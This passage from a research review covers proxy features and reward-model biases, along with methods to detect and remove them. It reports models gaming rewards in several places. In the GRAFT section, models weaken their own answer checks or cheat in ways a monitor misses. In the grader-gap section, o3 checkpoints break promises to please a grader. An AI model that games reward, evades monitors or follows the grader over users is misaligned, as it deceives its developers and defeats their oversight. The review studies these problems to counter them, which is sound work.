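The other correction was the edit to internal activations by Fein and colleagues. It still improved results for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, including Bu and colleagues' study of length-balancing, true quality fell in at least one setting. This count includes results from the review's own new tests. Another 12 reported that the trained policy improved, but did not measure enough other features to rule out contaminated success or, in Lamparth and colleagues' view, harmful substitution. The other 13 did not measure the trained policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses or provided the evidence needed to certify success, though this doesn't mean that the methods failed.

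### Which biases a policy exploits first

If several biases remain after a correction, it would help to know which one the policy is likely to exploit first. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as judge and added one bias to the reward in each run. Depending on the run, responses earned a bonus for certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise.

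The researchers measured how closely each feature was linked to real success in the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation began. They used an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature in successful responses}}{\text{odds of the feature in unsuccessful responses}}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit self-praise (odds ratio 0.53) at step 478, the format bias (0.86) at step 301, and the bias for certain words (1.09) at step 116. In three runs on health questions, the odds ratios were 0.57, 0.91 and 1.02, and exploitation began at steps 460, 91 and 68, respectively.

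Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with good work if the two often occur together. Since four of the six ratios were below 1, the clearest pattern is that policies were slower to exploit features that were less common in successful responses. However, there were only six runs, and a feature's initial frequency may also matter. Exploitation did not emerge in two further runs, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of the rewarded behaviour.

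The small model began exploiting the format bias early, but the bias then spread more slowly than the others, probably because the format was hard for the model to produce. When asked for the format directly, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

These results suggest that after a correction, a policy may first exploit biases that often accompany good responses. The experiments did not test this directly, because they never removed one bias while leaving another in place.

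### Testing corrections on the trained policy

One response to substitution is to correct several biases together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five stylistic biases, including length, the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks. Crome uses its tied pairs to target many features at once. By Lamparth and colleagues' theorem, however, removing several biases from audit data still does not guarantee that the trained policy's responses will be free of them.

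They recommend testing a correction with at least two different original policies, by either choosing the best of several responses or doing a short run of reinforcement learning. Developers should report true quality and, at a minimum, changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. This test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. It also compares averages, so it can miss a change that makes some responses more confident and others less.

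If quality falls, developers can try removing only part of the estimated effect. The full correction went too far if a partial one improves quality. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

Correlated features do not always lead to substitution. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore have increased sycophancy, but in their training experiment it had no statistically significant effect on how often the policy gave in to users.

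## Finding proxies that nobody named in advance

Researchers could correct both proxies in UrbanCars because they had put them there. Developers working with real data rarely have a complete list of proxies, and there is a simple argument that they need one. To weaken a correlation, a remedy must find or make examples in which the proxy points to the wrong answer. That requires knowing the proxy, so by this argument a proxy that nobody foresaw will survive.

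Some methods can weaken a proxy that nobody has named. Human edits to film reviews weakened proxies that nobody had listed, Just Train Twice estimates which examples belong to minority groups, and consistency training on one cue also weakened some others. But each of these methods relies on something else instead, such as knowledge of the target or an assumption about what networks learn first. Finding the proxy from inputs and labels alone would be more convenient.

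### Two features that can trade places

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible in general. In their example, two features and a label each take the value 0 or 1, and the features match the label in these shares of the data:

| | Second feature matches | Second feature doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| First feature matches | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| First feature doesn't match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

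The first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. Suppose the data come from two equally large environments, meaning parts of the data collected under different conditions, such as two hospitals. Two different processes could have produced the table:

| | First feature matches, environment 1 | Environment 2 | Second feature matches, environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
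| First feature is the target, second is the proxy | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Second feature is the target, first is the proxy | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

In both cases, the target's relation to the label stays the same across environments, while the proxy's changes. Pooling the environments makes the data from the two processes identical, so no algorithm can tell the processes apart, however many examples it has. Keeping the environments separate makes the stable feature easy to identify.

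Lin and colleagues tested this on two datasets of coloured handwritten digits. In one, the label depended on the digit's shape, and colour was the proxy; in the other, the roles were reversed. The proxy matched the label in only 10% of the test examples.

| Method | Environments known | Accuracy when shape is the target | Accuracy when colour is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
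| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL infers environments from the errors of a first model, assuming that this model relies on the proxy. On both datasets, standard training favoured colour and EIIL favoured shape, so each worked only when the feature it favoured suited the task. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, worked on both datasets.

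The general theorem covers any data in which a spurious feature is linked to the label. It rules out a method that works on every dataset, but a method can still work wherever its assumption holds. The missing information also doesn't have to be about the proxy. A developer who knows that the labels are meant to describe shapes can resolve the ambiguity in the digits without thinking about colour.

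### How different the environments must be

Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, infers environments from additional information z, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. It searches for the split of the data that makes the current features look least stable, while training the features to be stable under that split. Let H be the uncertainty that remains about the label y, and ρ(z) a split based on z. Under some further assumptions, the method identifies the target features x_v if and only if

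$$H\big(y \mid x_v, \rho(z)\big) = H(y \mid x_v), \qquad H(y \mid x_s) - H\big(y \mid x_s, \rho(z)\big) > 0$$

The first condition must hold for every split, so z must not contain information about the label beyond what the target features provide. The second must hold for at least one split per spurious feature x_s. If the link between birds and backgrounds changes with the season, the dates of the photographs can expose that link. But a watermark that matches the class equally often all year will look as stable as the bird. A developer cannot check the second condition for a proxy that nobody has identified.

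On CelebA portraits, the researchers trained a network to recognize smiles, with gender as the proxy. Worst-group accuracy was 47.6% with standard training, 63.5% when ZIN used four other attributes as z, and 67.3% when it used seven. Invariant risk minimization reached 75.0% with the true gender labels. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which is an odd choice because smiling lifts the cheeks and the first condition excludes information that depends on the label.

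Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how much the environments must differ. In their main example, k of the d dimensions of the input belong to the target. In environment e, the spurious features are

$$x_{sp} = \mu_e\, y + \text{noise}$$

where the vector μ_e gives the strength of each proxy in that environment. If μ_e is the same everywhere, nobody can identify the target features, even with unlimited data. Apart from rare exceptions, identification is possible if the differences between the μ_e cover every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. With 20 dimensions, 4 of which belong to the target, that means 17. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

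When the differences do cover every direction, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k\,(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where |ℰ| is the number of environments and γ measures how much they differ. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required, so a few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If it varies little, collecting data from different environments should help more than collecting more of the same. They also show, under an unproven assumption about computational hardness, that the target features can be identifiable and still take an impractical amount of computation to find.

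Their benchmark results give only weak evidence that diversity matters. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with invariant risk minimization rose from 74% in the "low diversity" setting to 86% in the "high diversity" setting. But the second setting also had a much weaker spurious correlation, and standard training, which ignores environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

Splitting the data by one proxy can leave another hidden. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two proxies that are independent within each class. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of images and a watermark matches it in 90%. If a method splits the images by whether the background matches, the watermark still matches in 90% of each group. The watermark then looks as stable across the groups as the bird, so the best classifier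 under a criterion that favors such stability still uses it.

### The creature words

An unforeseen proxy can go unexplained for a long time, even in a deployed product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. This did not look alarming at the time, but the habit grew more common with GPT-5.4.

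OpenAI then found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in one optional personality, "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest. To find the cause, staff compared responses to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style tended to score the responses with these words higher, so creature words had become a proxy for playfulness.

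The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to transfer between the two conditions and to a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's responses as data for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". A further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

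In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered examples containing them from the training data. These remedies are simple, but OpenAI could apply them only after someone had identified the words and their source. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the change. Filtering may not be enough, since removing all bold type from fine-tuning data did not stop another model from using it. Users noticed the goblins because they were strange, and a proxy that made answers slightly more confident would have been harder to spot.

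### Searching for patterns in text

Several recent methods try to find such proxies before users do. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for text classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another.
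3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning. If the classifier's prediction shifts, the classifier relies on the pattern.
4. The programs divide the training data into groups, which the developer balances to retrain the last layer.

On MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, including the known link between negation and contradiction. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern had a very strong link to the label, but neither model relied on it, so a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it.

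On CivilComments, the patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities, missing "male" and "female". Worst-group accuracy with BERT rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with hand-made group labels. A simpler search that applied the same statistical tests only to single words found insults but none of the identities, and gave 68.2% worst-group accuracy. Last-layer retraining did not help on sentence pairs, but training the classifier alongside a simple model of the discovered patterns raised accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a test in which sentences can share most of their words without one following from the other.

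UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes topic, style and other properties that depend on meaning. It also has no reliable way to distinguish a proxy from the target. One of the ten patterns it found on CivilComments was derogatory language, which is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK's first two steps to RewardBench 2, they found that apologetic refusals were very strongly linked to the preferred response on safety questions, but a refusal may be the right response to those questions.

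### Explaining a reward model's choices

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to short programs by training a language model, the explainer, to describe in ordinary words why a reward model scored one response above another. To test an explanation, a language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. The researchers then train the explainer to favour passing explanations over failing ones.

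For one reward model, this training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Across three reward models and three explainers, the share after training ranged from 38% to 48%, so most explanations still failed at least one test.

To correct the reward model, the researchers select behaviours that seem unrelated to quality, add them to responses that people rejected, and train the reward model to keep preferring the responses that people chose. They report less reward hacking with little loss of general accuracy. A person or model must still judge which behaviours are unrelated to quality, and that judge can share the reward model's bias. Adding a behaviour only to rejected responses can also make the reward model penalise a behaviour it used to favour, as happened with structured responses in the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues.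 The explainer also started with hints, because its training data included examples of known biases.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, using reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable list of scoring criteria. A developer could find an unexpected criterion in such a list, but would still have to recognize it as a mistake.

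### Blocking the strongest direction of a fine-tune

GRASP needs no description of the proxy at all. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, designed it for cases such as the emergent misalignment that narrow fine-tuning can cause. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
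2. Find the strongest direction of each change, given by its first pair of singular vectors u and v.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and train again from the start, removing that direction from every gradient g:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

The model can still use whatever it had already learned along this direction, but fine-tuning can hardly add to it.

The method assumes that the strongest direction represents the proxy. The researchers prove this is approximately true under three conditions. The proxy must push the weights the same way in every example, as a malicious persona might. The intended task must be varied enough to spread its effect over many directions. And the link between proxy and task must be improbable under the original model, so that it produces large gradients.

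When a model with 1.5 billion parameters was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 2.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with GRASP, though these shares correspond to only about 20 and 4 answers out of 800. In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP reduced the share from 4.0% to 0.0%. The model still produced vulnerable code, the intended task here, nearly as often as with ordinary fine-tuning (92.3% against 93.9%).

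The third test used real Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose to 0.397. The substance of the model's financial advice scored 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.99 after fine-tuning with GRASP.

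Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly meet their conditions. If a task is narrow, the task's own effect may be the strongest direction. The guarantee then doesn't apply, but the algorithm still removes that direction. The researchers recommend inspecting the direction before removing it, which again requires someone to recognize the proxy.

### Confining the cheating that a monitor detects

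During reinforcement learning, a monitor may detect some ways of cheating on a task and miss others. If the developer lowers the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, the policy can learn to cheat in the ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from each response.

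GRAFT adds two small sets of parameters, called adapters, to a frozen model. If the monitor flags a response, only the "forget" adapter learns from it, at double strength. Otherwise both adapters learn. The "retain" adapter also trains by itself on anchor tasks, which ideally allow no cheating. Up to a scaling factor, the gradients are

$$g_{\text{retain}} = \sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell \;+ \sum_{\text{anchor}} \nabla \ell, \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell \;+\; 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} \nabla \ell$$

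After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. Since a flag doesn't lower the reward, the policy gains nothing by evading the monitor.

In the largest reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and returned a program to check its own answer. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by removing a rule from the check, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first trick. With a penalty, the model stopped using that trick but removed a rule from the check in about 26% of its responses. With GRAFT, it used the first trick in up to 38% of responses during training, but almost never cheated after the researchers deleted the forget adapter. When cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

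The model never learned the undetected tricks in this experiment, so the result does not show that GRAFT removes them. The first trick already earned the full reward, so the model had little reason to explore others. Better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for using words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor missed only "indeed", and when trained with a penalty, the model used that word consistently. Across the six tasks, deleting the forget adapter reduced both detected and undetected forms of cheating more than any other method.

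The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding agents. The agents cheated in half of the recordings, and a fifth of those were labelled as cheating. When prompted to cheat on 99 tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of them. Without that prompt, most methods rarely cheated and the differences between them were unclear. The labelled recordings were a random sample of the cheating, so this experiment did not test what happens when a monitor always misses one kind of cheating.

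GRAFT therefore assumes that a monitor catches some of the cheating and that what the forget adapter learns from those cases also covers the cases the monitor misses. If the second assumption fails, the model can still cheat after the adapter is deleted. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter, and the final model often performed worse on its task than one trained with a penalty. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary for Anthropic's research blog, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress that the models were small and the monitors simple.

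### Seeking whatever the grader rewards

Some proxy goals match the target on all the training data. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program, a person or a reward model) scores the policy's responses. A policy could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, points out that policies with these two goals behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

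Ordinary augmentation can't separate the goal of answering correctly from the goal of following the grader. If a model follows users' guesses, a developer can add prompts with wrong guesses, and a grader that rewards correct answers will give the model less reward for following them. No added prompt can penalize following the grader in this way, because the grader determines the reward. Both goals lead to the same response when the grader is right, and when it makes a mistake, training rewards the policy that follows the grader.

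A developer can still measure the tendency by changing what the model believes about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents state that graders reward a certain feature f, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, while users or the developer prefer the alternative. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use f:

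$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f\big(\text{grader wants } f\big) - \text{rate}_f\big(\text{grader wants the alternative}\big)$$

If the copies use f in 70% and 40% of their programs, the gap is 30 points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the user's preference has a negative gap. The two preferences must conflict because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might use f because it inferred that users wanted it too, or because it had read so much about f.

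The researchers applied this to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. Whether a late checkpoint kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, but this mattered much less for an early checkpoint.

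Nobody knows o3's true goals, so the researchers tested the method on models whose dispositions they or others had shaped. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on its tasks had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the favoured authority each time on short programming tasks.

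The measurement does not provide a remedy. If a developer trained a model on the invented documents and rewarded it for siding with the user, a reward-seeking model could comply just to earn the reward. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that penalizing misbehaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what earns a reward, and they recommend testing for reward-seeking throughout training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help developers find the cause of reward-seeking instead of penalizing its effects.
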